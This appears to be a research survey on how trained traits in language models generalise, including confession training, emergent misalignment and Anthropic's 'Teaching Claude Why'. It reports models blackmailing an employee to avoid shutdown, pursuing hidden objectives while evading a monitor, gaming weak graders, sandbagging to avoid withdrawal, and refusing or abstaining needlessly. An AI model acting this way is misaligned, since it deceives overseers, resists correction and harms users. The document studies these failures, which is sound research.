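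Poor estimates of their own accuracy don't fully explain the models' behavior. In a further test, Moon told the models how likely each answer was to be right and asked whether to give it. The models averaged 0.037 on Moon's measure of response to the threshold, where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

Moon then tried to train the missing behaviour into OLMo 3 7B. In the training examples, the model answered when its estimated chance of being right was above the threshold and abstained when it was below. The thresholds were 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold and none at 90%. At 30%, which was not used in training, it should have answered more questions than at 50%, but it answered only 17%.

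A request for brevity also undid the abstention. At a threshold of 75%, the trained model answered 1% of questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, it answered at least 93%. The request doesn't affect what the model knows, so a model with a general disposition to avoid guessing would hardly have changed its behaviour. Training on four thresholds instead of two made the model answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, but the same request still undid the abstention.

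Moon also tested whether OLMo had learned which questions it could answer itself, by training a copy on labels that described what a different model knew. The copy chose which questions to answer about as well as the one trained on OLMo's own labels, so OLMo had apparently learned which questions are generally hard instead. Qwen2.5-7B did better with its own labels than with another model's, and at a threshold it had not seen, it scored higher than it would have by always abstaining. That result comes from one training run and 500 questions, but it shows that the failure is not universal. The same check would help in interpreting the models' hedges in Eikema and colleagues' study.

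### A preference for safer gambles

Caution can also mean turning down a gamble. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to train this preference because it might make an AI system with harmful goals less dangerous. Such a system might accept a modest payment for cooperating with people rather than take a small chance of gaining far more by rebelling.

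They wanted a specific degree of caution, which they defined by a formula for how much the model should value a gain of *x* dollars:

value = −e^(−0.01*x*)

Each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. A coin toss for $100 or nothing has an average value of −0.684, the same as a guaranteed $38. The model should therefore take a guaranteed $40 over the coin toss. But it should also take a 75% chance of $600 over a guaranteed $5, so a model that always chose the safest option would fail.

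Dhoot and colleagues described this character in a constitution of 8 to 13 statements, such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". They then used on-policy distillation. The teacher was the model with the constitution in its prompt, and the student was the same model without it. They trained the student on 960 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for a 20% raise. The training rewarded it for writing what the teacher would have written, never for picking the right gamble. The main tests used menus of gambles with exact probabilities, a format absent from the training.

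The table shows how often each model made the choice that fits the formula, before and after training. Each row uses whichever of 12 constitutions worked best for that model with its own money. The last column comes from a test for excessive caution.

| Model | Its own money | Its own GPU hours | Lives saved | A user's money | Excessive caution avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% → 91% | 23% → 81% | 15% → 15% | 21% → 26% | 82% → 62% |
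| Gemma 4 12B | 10% → 86% | 19% → 75% | 16% → 32% | 23% → 57% | 79% → 76% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 44% → 54% | 37% → 54% | 39% → 33% | 45% → 55% | 60% → 55% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 19% → 39% | 29% → 43% | 28% → 28% | 32% → 40% | 68% → 63% |

In the Gemma models, the preference carried over strongly from money to GPU hours (time on the processors that run AI models), but weakly or not at all to saving lives. The weak result for lives may not be a failure of far transfer. Under the constitution, the model's caution applies to its own resources, and it should follow a user's preferences when handling the user's money. A model that had learned this well might treat lives differently from the GPU hours, which belonged to the model in the test. It is more surprising that Gemma 4 12B became so much more cautious with a user's money.

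With the constitution in their prompts, all four models chose correctly about 85% to 88% of the time with their own money, so the Qwen models could play the character. But training instilled much less of that character in Qwen than in Gemma, at least on these menus.

Other formats gave almost the opposite result for the two larger models. Dhoot and colleagues hid the choice in a longer piece of work, had the model act through a software tool, replaced the probabilities with words, or asked it to divide a budget. On these four tests, the trained Qwen3.8 27B averaged 95% and the trained Gemma 4 31B averaged 75%. In another test, where the right choice was always to accept a favourable gamble, Qwen accepted 98% of the gambles. Gemma refused all 64, although its teacher, with the same constitution, had accepted every one. Gemma also never put any of its budget into the gamble on the budget questions,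 and its answers there were usually about two tokens long.

Gemma seems to have learned to play safe in these situations without learning how much caution they called for. Similarly, a model can learn to refuse more questions without getting better at choosing which ones to refuse. The constitution included an instruction to write out the calculation before choosing, and Qwen usually wrote about 2,450 tokens on a budget question. The menu tests, however, came with instructions to think briefly and return only the choice, which may be partly why Qwen did worse on them.

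Direct copying had problems with new formats too. Dhoot and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on 1,000 worked answers to gambles in the menu format. On the budget questions, the Qwen models trained this way usually gave a nine-token answer that put everything into the gamble. Averaged over the four new formats that rewarded caution, this and two similar methods scored 46% to 57% on the Qwen models, compared with 90% and 95% for character training. On the Gemma models, the best of the three methods beat character training. The comparison somewhat favours character training, because its scores come from the best of 12 constitutions, while the other methods had one run each.

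The training also affected a preference that the constitution did not mention. All four models became more likely on average to choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later. In Qwen3.8 27B, the rate rose from 33% to between 68% and 78%, depending on the constitution. An operator who wanted only caution about gambles might not want an impatient model, even if taking a reward now may seem like the safe choice.

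### Admitting mistakes and hidden objectives

Honesty about oneself differs from caution about facts because a model may have a reason to conceal the truth. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested whether training a model to admit small mistakes would also lead it to admit something it had been told to hide.

Li and colleagues wrote 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and turned them into 770 conversations. In half of them, the model answers correctly and, when the user asks, confirms that its answer was true. In the other half, it answers wrongly and, when asked, admits that its answer was false. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on both of the model's turns, so the training taught it to give wrong answers as well as to admit them.

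The test was very different. The model worked through tasks of 20 to 150 turns while secretly pursuing a second objective from its system prompt. In one task, it had to book only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. In another, it had to share the user's location with an outside email address. The prompt included an instruction to keep the objective confidential. Afterwards, Li and colleagues asked the model whether it had a second objective.

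The F1 score used here is high only if the model admits most real hidden objectives and rarely claims one that doesn't exist. The original model always denied having a hidden objective and scored 0. After training, the model scored 0.98, with false admissions in at most 1% of cases. Further questions drew out between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

One variation suggests that the model learned more than a phrase. Li and colleagues kept the wrong answers in the conversations but trained the model only on the admissions, and it then revealed almost nothing about its hidden objectives. This is likely because the original model already judged such answers correctly 99% of the time, so it had little to learn from the admissions. Training it to give wrong answers lowered that figure to 72%, leaving more misjudgments for the admissions to correct.

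The second variation used very hard questions on which the model consistently believed a wrong answer. Training the model to call that answer false, which was accurate but contradicted its belief, removed most of the effect on hidden objectives. Much of the effect returned when the model learned to call the answer true, which was inaccurate but matched its belief. The words were the same in both cases. Admissions seem to generalise when they report what the model believes, which is also what R-Tuning aims for.

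An important weakness of the test is that the model could confess only by disobeying its system prompt, so a model that had become worse at following system prompts would look more honest. Li and colleagues found some evidence of this. When a system prompt conflicted with a user's request, the original model followed the system prompt 72% of the time and the trained model 61%. They doubt that this drop is the main cause of the change in confessions, because it is much smaller. The hidden objectives were also written in the prompt, and an objective acquired in training might be harder for a model to describe.

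Confessing did not stop the model from misbehaving either. It completed its hidden objectives about as often as before and evaded an automated monitor just as well. The training examples had shown admissions made after the misbehavior, and the model became more honest only when asked.

### Honesty training and ordinary chat

Researchers gave GPT-4.1 its secret, but *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied models that already withheld information. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misrepresent topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer questions about these topics truthfully, so they have at least some of the relevant knowledge.

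Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics. In some examples, the system prompt encouraged deception but the model answered honestly. In others, the model confessed to having deceived the user in its previous reply. They trained only on the honest responses, then asked 90 questions about censored topics, ten times each. Across the ten attempts, the smaller model revealed 26% of the relevant facts before the training and 73% after it. The examples contained none of these facts, so the training must have led the model to reveal knowledge it already had.

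Casademunt and colleagues also trained on Alpaca, an ordinary set of chat examples, and this made the answers more truthful too, though not by as much as the honesty examples did. Alpaca served as something like an active control, so only the difference between the two effects is evidence that honest content mattered.

Further training of almost any kind might weaken the habit of censoring. A model that loses a trained habit of lying about Tiananmen Square will give more honest answers without having acquired a disposition to be honest. But this can't be the whole explanation, because when Casademunt and colleagues kept the same chat questions and replaced the responses with ones written by a DeepSeek model, the trained model's answers became less honest. DeepSeek's models are also censored, and perhaps the trained model inferred something about the author from the style of those responses,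 as Marks and colleagues' account would suggest, although the examples were not about censored topics.

The honesty examples still worked better than ordinary chat, so they probably had some effect of their own. To show that the model had gained a general disposition to honesty, researchers would need to find that it also became more honest on subjects where no earlier training had taught it to lie. None of the methods Casademunt and colleagues tried, whether or not they involved training, removed false answers completely.

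### Confessions with a separate reward

Reinforcement learning can discourage honesty, because a model that admits to a flawed answer may lose the reward it would have earned by hiding the flaw. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) addresses this by prompting the model, after it answers, to write a confession, which lists everything the answer should have done, whether it did so, and any doubts. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the answer.

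OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour, many of them unlike its training. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That would be about 9% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in half of all cases, but 44% if it misbehaved in only a tenth. Most of the failures came from confusion, such as not realising it had made a mistake, so they reflect limited ability more than dishonesty.

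Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why confession training doesn't need a perfect grader. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, so faking earns more reward on average. When the model then has to confess, denying the fake might also fool the grader half the time. But an honest confession can point to the exact line of code that cheats, which the grader can easily check. If that convinces the grader more than half the time, confessing earns more reward on average than denying.

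They tested the idea by deliberately using a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. One prompt asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement. As training went on, the model fooled the grader more often in its answers, while the accuracy of its confessions when it had failed rose to nearly 100%.

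In this experiment, honest confessions did not make the main answers more honest. The same model could write a false word count for the user and admit it in the confession. This is expected, since the training rewarded successful deception in the answer and honesty in the confession. The same weights produce both outputs, so honesty could have spread from one to the other, but any such effect was too small to outweigh the reward for cheating. Barak and colleagues describe confessions as a way to report misalignment, not prevent it.

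The honesty within the confessions was fairly broad. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training, using tests unlike the training tasks. The model's confessions were mostly right even before training when it had behaved well. Training made it more likely to state plainly that it had failed an objective when it had misbehaved, instead of saying that it was unsure. An exception was a test in which a model could avoid being withdrawn from use by deliberately scoring badly. The trained model often admitted giving wrong answers on this test but didn't say why.

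A model loses nothing by being honest in a confession, which makes confessions useful but also makes them poor evidence of a disposition to be honest. OpenAI's model was explicitly asked for the truth and had been rewarded for giving it. Li and colleagues' model provides somewhat better evidence, because it confessed despite an instruction to keep quiet.

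## Experiments in which a trained trait spreads to new situations

Training on honest admissions about school questions led a model to disclose hidden objectives in much longer tasks. Other traits have spread to situations even less like their training examples, and the best-known case was unintended.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment. The trained model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new tasks. It also gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time to questions unrelated to code. These answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and praise for Nazi ideology. The original model gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues call the effect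 *emergent misalignment*.

Copies trained on secure code or trained to comply with harmful requests did not change in this way, so neither training on code nor a weaker habit of refusing explains the effect by itself. The effect also appeared in a pretrained model with no post-training, which fits the idea that a model infers what sort of author wrote its training examples.

The spread was broad but uneven. Misaligned answers were more common when a question resembled the training format, for instance when the model had to write its answer as Python code. A trait may also sometimes spread through something other than the visible content of the examples. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, training on number sequences written by a misaligned model made another model misaligned, even after the researchers had removed 666 and other numbers with bad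 associations. To show that a model has learned from what its examples express, researchers need to rule out other explanations.

### Reactions written from one belief

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, ran an experiment with unusually thorough controls. They started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable, affects a person's immediate thoughts, the rules they live by, what they remember, how they explain events and how they cope. If language models work in a similar way, training one only on the immediate thoughts should change the rest too.

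The experiment used six beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and their opposites, being worthy, lovable or capable. GPT-4o wrote brief first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of each belief. The reactions almost never named the belief. Wu and colleagues then took ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion weights, and trained a separate copy of each model for each belief, using about 343 reactions per copy. The events and questions were the same for every copy, so only the replies differed.

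To see what else had changed, Wu and colleagues used a questionnaire written by clinicians. It describes 96 situations, each with six replies, one for each belief. Nine other clinicians who had not seen the key matched 79.5% of the replies to the intended belief, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Wu and colleagues treated the reply to which a model assigned the highest probability, after adjusting for length, as its choice.

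The questionnaire covers eight levels of thinking. Wu and colleagues set aside the trained level and two others that overlapped with the training material, leaving five: general statements about oneself, rules for living, ways of coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events. Before training, the models chose each belief one time in six on average. After training, they chose the trained belief on 31% to 41% of the items at these five levels, a rise of 14 to 24 percentage points depending on the model. This was about as large as the rise at the trained level.

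Any fine-tuning might change a model's choices, so Wu and colleagues also trained copies of three models on neutral replies to the same events. In every comparison, the copy trained on a belief chose that belief more often than the neutral copy did.

The models might also have picked replies that sounded like their training text. No reply in the questionnaire appeared word for word in the training examples, but in one model, choices shifted by 39 points on the third of items where resemblance to the training text most favoured the trained belief, compared with 15 points on the third where it did so least. Similar wording can therefore explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

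The results count against a third possibility, that the models only became gloomier or more cheerful. A model that had only become gloomier would choose the three negative beliefs about equally often, so the trained one would receive about a third of its negative choices. The trained belief instead received 46% to 52% of the choices that shared its mood. The exception was training on the belief of being unlovable, which raised choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable". The clinicians also confused those two more than any other negative pair.

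These results are good evidence that training on a few hundred short displays can instill something more general than the displays. But what the models acquired was less like a human belief than the questionnaire scores suggest. Someone who feels incapable would presumably show it more in an exam than at a party, but the models showed it no more in one than in the other. When Wu and colleagues subtracted the score each reply received after the bare prompt "Say something", the shift in one model fell from over 20 points to 6.1 and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. In Perkins and colleagues' terms, the models had gained an inclination but little sensitivity to occasion.

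### More caution, but no better aimed

Wu and colleagues also tested behaviour outside the questionnaire by giving the models 817 multiple-choice factual questions with an added "I don't know" option. Copies trained on the belief that they were incapable chose this option more often than copies trained on the belief that they were capable. Without the option, both kinds of copy answered about the same number of questions correctly, so their knowledge seems to have been about equal.

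The table shows how likely each copy was to choose "I don't know" on questions that both copies had answered correctly without that option. The last column gives the difference between the copies on all 817 questions.

| Model | "Capable" copy, questions both got right | "Incapable" copy, questions both got right | Difference | Difference on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first run | 3.1% | 9.8% | 6.7 points | 6.8 points |
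| Llama 3.1 8B, second run | 4.4% | 12.1% | 7.7 points | 7.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, third run | 3.7% | 12.9% | 9.2 points | 8.7 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.6% | 20.3% | 16.7 points | 15.8 points |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3.6% | 14.7% | 11.1 points | 11.9 points |

On questions that both had answered correctly, the "incapable" copies were about three to six times as likely to choose "I don't know". The last two columns are almost equal, so the extra "I don't know" answers were spread about evenly over questions the models could and couldn't answer. If the training had made the models better judges of their own knowledge, those answers would have fallen mainly on questions they got wrong.

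Memorisation of the phrase "I don't know" does not explain this. The phrase appeared in 4 of the 343 reactions written from the belief of being incapable and in 5 of those written from the belief of being worthless, yet the "worthless" copies used it less. The "incapable" copies were also 9 to 14 points more likely than the "capable" ones to stop trying after hearing that an answer was wrong. The trait that spread seems to have been a tendency to give up, which resembles humility on any test that counts only admissions of ignorance.

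Before each test, Wu and colleagues predicted which belief would affect it most. Two predictions clearly held in every set of models: the one about "I don't know" and one that "worthless" copies would less often state a need of their own. Others failed; for example, the models' beliefs had no reliable effect on whether they conformed to a user's wrong answer. Beck's theory was a useful but incomplete guide to where the training would spread.

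### Traits of characters in stories

Developers usually train a model on replies it is meant to give as itself. Wu and colleagues found that training on reactions written this way shifted Llama 3.1 8B's choices by 22.0 points, and that the same sentences still shifted them by 16.5 points when presented as the thoughts of someone called Sam.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models only to write stories about people. In one experiment, 100 of the 6,000 stories showed a character who gives another person good advice, receives an insult, and then gives subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. GPT-4.1 trained on the full set gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. When the stories contained no sabotage, the rate after an insult was 0.9%. The test conversations covered new topics, such as a kitchen circuit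 breaker that kept tripping.

In the second experiment, each training story showed one person helping another with either spreadsheets or a personal crisis, and always helping well. The trait appeared only in the narration, never in what the characters said. The narration hinted at the helper's feelings, for example by describing fingers that settled happily on the keyboard or stopped in mid-air. The researchers removed any story that stated a preference outright. After training Kimi K2.6 on the remaining stories, they asked it which of two tasks it would rather do.

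| Stories used in training | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over finding comforting books or films |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Helper's feelings not shown | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The model could not have copied a statement such as "I'd rather not do spreadsheets", because the stories contained none. It must have connected the body language to a preference and the preference to its own choices. The preference also spread to logic puzzles, which were not in the stories, but almost all of that effect came from the helpers who liked spreadsheets. The researchers measured only what the model said it would choose, so a model that "dislikes" spreadsheets might still do them just as well.

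Some characters influenced the model more than others. In another set of stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows. The trained model talked about bees in about 50% of conversations and crows in about 10%. It switched to crows when a system prompt told it to be dismissive, so it had learned both habits and associated each with a kind of character.

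These findings are hard to explain with the strictest version of the inferred-author argument. A story about Alex is not evidence about the character of the chatbot that tells it, and no familiar type of person talks about bees on hearing the word "don't". *Story Imprinting* suggests instead that a model transfers a pattern between situations when it represents them in similar ways. If so, a developer should pay attention to who displays a trait as well as the trait itself. The effect may be weaker in practice, because the stories would be a tiny part of a developer's training data. In an experiment on a pretrained model, mixing the stories with text similar to pretraining data made the transfer much weaker.

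### How far a trait will spread

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern that would help developers predict how far a trait will spread. They trained five models on examples of unsafe advice or flattery in one subject and tested them in others. Varying the number of examples, the length of training and other settings produced models that showed the trait at very different rates.

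The rate in the trained subject predicted the rate in each new subject through a simple formula:

*z*(rate in new subject) ≈ *a* + *b* × *z*(rate in trained subject)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. The numbers *a* and *b* depend on the pair of subjects. Suppose *a* is −0.5 and *b* is 0.6 for medicine and home repairs. A model that gives unsafe advice on 50% of medical questions should then give it on about 31% of home repair questions. If the medical rate is 90%, the home repair rate should be about 61%.

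For each of the 14 pairs of subjects in the main analysis, one line fitted all five models well. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted a model's results from a line fitted only to the other four, the predictions typically explained about two-thirds of the variation in unsafe advice and 94% in flattery. The method can't predict spread to an untested subject, because a developer has to test several models in that subject before fitting the line.

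Common ways of limiting how much training changes a model, such as penalising large weights, mostly moved it along the same line. They reduced the spread only by teaching the trait less well. Training only the last few layers lowered *b* for unsafe advice, so a model could learn the trait in one subject and show less of it elsewhere. But flattery was about as common in new subjects as in the trained one, whichever layers were trained.

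Behaviours also tend to spread further when the persona active during training is close to the default persona. Zhao and colleagues used this finding to confine behaviours to the system prompt used in training. While training a model under that prompt, they penalised any change in how it responded without a system prompt. Ordinary training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" made Qwen3-4B mention goblins in 56% of its responses under that prompt and 39% under others. With the penalty, the figures were 61% and 4.5%.

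The same penalty also worked in reinforcement learning on programming tasks whose grader had a loophole. Without it, the model exploited the loophole in about 50% of its responses under the training prompt, and in 54% under a prompt that forbade this. With the penalty, it did so in at most 0.2% under any prompt tested, and it solved nearly as many tasks properly. This penalty seems to succeed where penalising large weights failed because it limits changes to specified behaviour rather than change in general. However, one study measured spread between subjects and the other measured spread between system prompts.

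Predicting which other traits will change is harder. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, strengthened each of 24 traits in turn and measured the effect on the rest. The average side effect was about a quarter as large as the intended one. Some side effects were the opposite of what one would expect in a person. For example, fine-tuning models to be cooperative made them less caring toward users and more compliant with harmful requests. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions of the side effects correlated with the results at only about 0.35.

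### Rewarding good conduct

Most of these experiments used copied text and spread traits that no developer would want. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to spread good ones. They chose 15 traits, such as honesty, openness to correction and avoiding unnecessary risk. A language model then wrote realistic conversations in which each trait would be hard to maintain, set in 12 fields that included health, law and engineering. For example, someone might want help coming off a medication safely, or an engineer might want to install a risky update. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response.

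These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning, and the other 95% was OpenAI's usual material. The baseline received the same amount of training on the usual material alone, which makes it a kind of active control. The model trained on the conversations did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 tests of deception, cheating, safety, health advice and similar matters. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It did significantly better, in the statistical sense, on 30 tests and significantly worse on 3.

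Some of the tests resembled the training conversations, so Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two more models to check whether the gains extended to fields absent from the added conversations. One model received conversations from every field except health and science, and it improved on tests of health and mental health. The other received only health conversations. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health, and its average gain across all 19 was 11.3 points. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, although none of the added conversations was about programming.

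A model can also score well on safety tests by refusing to answer. The trained model refused 23.9% of the requests in these tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and its refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the questions both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, so it had not just learned to refuse more often, as some models trained to abstain had.

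The model might also have recognised that it was being tested. Sixteen of the tests used material from real conversations with users, which should be harder to recognise as a test. The trained model did better on 14 of them, though by an average of only 3.6 points. The whole effect is therefore unlikely to come from recognising artificial tests, but the benefit in ordinary use may be smaller than the headline figure.

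### Whether the good conduct lasts under pressure

A disposition should persist under some pressure to act otherwise. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this by preceding health questions with a prompt that steered the models towards misleading and careless advice. The baseline model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt that encouraged careful advice helped both models about equally, so the training had not made the model less responsive to prompts in general.

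They also fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice. For this test, they compared it with a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning.

| Test | Fall in score, model without reinforcement learning | Fall in score, model rewarded for good traits |
|---|---|---|
| Health conversations | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Health questions from clinicians | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
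| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the bad conduct spread much less in the model that had been rewarded for good traits. The other model had received no reinforcement learning, so the difference could come from reinforcement learning in general, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. The test with harmful prompts is stronger evidence because it used the matched baseline.

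### Why rewarding differs from copying

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the wording of its examples. A model that writes "please be careful" in the right place has matched those words, whatever it goes on to recommend. Under reinforcement learning, the model writes its own response, and any wording can earn the reward if it meets the criteria. With a good grader, cautious wording earns nothing by itself, because the reward depends on what the whole response does. A response that urges caution and then tells the patient to stop the medication overnight will score badly.

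In one of OpenAI's control experiments, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for being helpful and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for good traits improved significantly on seven. Practice in difficult situations was evidently not enough without a reward for handling them well.

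However, they did not train a model to copy good responses to the same conversations, so their study can't show that copying would have worked less well. Hunter and colleagues did compare the two methods and found that they had different side effects. The side effects of fine-tuning on 50 examples had a correlation of 0.71 with those of the same method on other models, but only 0.42 with those of reinforcement learning. They ran each combination only once, and the difference doesn't show that either method's side effects were better.

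Reinforcement learning also has a weakness that copying lacks. If the grader scores hedging phrases as good judgement, as the judge in Sadasivan's first evaluation did, the model will learn to produce more of them.

### Shifting a tendency and creating a capacity

Training on copied examples of self-correction mostly taught models to announce a check rather than find their errors, yet training on a few hundred remarks about late buses changed how models answered factual questions. One explanation is that the traits in this section required no new ability. A large language model can already write a gloomy remark, recommend something dangerous or prefer one task to another, so training only has to make these behaviors more likely. But to find its own mistake, a model has to do a second calculation and get right what it got wrong the first time.

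The share of errors that a model fixes is roughly how often it checks multiplied by how often a check succeeds. As a hypothetical example, suppose training raises the rate of checking from 10% to 90%. If 40% of checks succeed, the share of errors fixed rises from 4% to 36%. If only 2% succeed, it rises from 0.2% to 1.8%, and a researcher would probably miss the change even though the tendency to check rose by the same amount.

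Wu and colleagues' work offers some support for this explanation. When they described a belief in the prompt to untrained models, they saw the same effects on behaviour in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. Most of the models could evidently act this way already. But no prompt in the comparison raised Qwen3-8B's rate of "I don't know" by more than 2.2 points, while training raised it by 15.8. So when a prompt fails to produce a tendency, training may still produce it.

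*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about reasoning. It argues that 1,000 worked examples can greatly improve a model's reasoning because the model already had the ability from pretraining and learned only to write out the steps. It also asserts that no amount of post-training can bring out an ability that pretraining did not supply. That claim is hard to test, because whenever training succeeds, someone can say that the model already had the ability. Thorndike's theory of identical elements had the same weakness.

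To avoid this circularity, researchers have to measure what a model has before they train it. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) did so for factual relations, using models fine-tuned on new relations built from ones they had seen in pretraining. The models generalised better when a simple formula could already read the answers to the original relation from their internal activity, and this predicted generalisation better than whether the models could recall the answers. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) likewise found that a model's internal representations before fine-tuning predict how it will generalise afterwards. Both results support the idea that fine-tuning builds mostly on what a model already has, though findings about facts may not apply to traits.

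Researchers also score the two kinds of experiment differently, which explains part of the contrast. They usually count how often a behaviour appears when studying traits, but how often it works when studying self-correction. Self-correction training succeeded if scored by how often the behaviour appears, since models wrote "let me reconsider" on new problems. Wu and colleagues' "incapable" models failed if scored by whether their extra caution worked, since they showed it on the wrong questions as often as on the right ones.

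OpenAI's results are harder to fit into this scheme. The trained model gave better and more cautious answers, and scored 7.1 points higher on a test of software engineering. It may have gained new abilities or used its existing ones more carefully. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not measure how well the original model could do on these tests when told exactly what a good response required, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

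A direct test would take several models that differ in how many of their own errors they can find when told to look, and train them all on the same examples of self-correction. If the explanation is right, the models should all start checking more often, by similar amounts, but the number of errors they fix should rise mainly in those that were already good at finding them. A large rise in a model that could find almost none before training would count strongly against the explanation.

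## Experiments that compare showing good conduct with explaining it

A developer can train a model on examples of good conduct alone or add the reasons for it. Judd made a similar comparison when he explained refraction to some of his dart-throwers and left the others to practise without the explanation. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two studies that tried both approaches on language models.

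### Declining to misbehave, with and without reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to correct a fault that Anthropic had found a year earlier. In one invented scenario, an AI agent reads a company's emails, learns that an employee is about to shut it down, and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Models from several developers threatened to expose the affair. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, *Teaching Claude why*.

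Kutasov and colleagues mostly used three tests of this kind, which tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

The researchers first trained the model on situations very like the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios and responded to them, and a second model picked out about 10,000 responses in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. After fine-tuning on these, Claude Sonnet 4 still misbehaved 15% of the time on the tests.

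Kutasov and colleagues then collected new responses to such scenarios with extra instructions in the system prompt. The most effective instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. In the new responses, the model discussed ethics at more length. The researchers removed the instructions before training so that the model would learn to respond this way without them. After training, the rate of misconduct fell to about 3%. They found a similar pattern when they cut the training sets to 8,000 transcripts each, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

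Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their comparison supports this but doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, because the extra instructions could have improved the assistant's actions as well as its explanations. For example, an assistant told to be transparent might report a problem to its managers, where another would just ignore the temptation. The ordinary responses also contained some reasons, so the experiment compared a little ethical reasoning with a lot. In one published example, the model refused to sabotage a rival system because that would "compromise my integrity".

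### Advice for people with dilemmas

In the most efficient training set, the AI faced no temptation at all. A user described an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Kutasov and colleagues made these conversations in five steps:

1. They showed Claude its constitution and a summary of the fault, which was a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. Claude listed the relevant principles.
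2. Claude invented situations that would test each principle and wrote a system prompt and a user's message for each.
3. Claude revised these prompts to remove anything unrealistic, such as users who introduced themselves by name.
4. Claude answered each prompt with a relevant part of the constitution in view.
5. A new copy of Claude compared the answer with that part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit more closely.

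In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure because the choice depends on details of the grid and should be made by the people responsible for it. Claude asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests automating only the steps that are easy to reverse.

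| Training examples | Average misconduct on the three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Assistant resists temptation (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Assistant resists temptation and reasons about ethics (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| The same kind of examples (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without step 3 | 2% |
| Advice to users, without step 5 | 19% |

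Training on the advice worked as well as 28 times as much training on imitations of the tests. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of misconduct. Training on the imitations had reduced misconduct on the tests without improving conduct more generally.

The tests changed the role and format considerably, from advising a person in a chat to acting alone with a company's email. They changed the moral subject less, because the advice set began with a description of the fault they measured.

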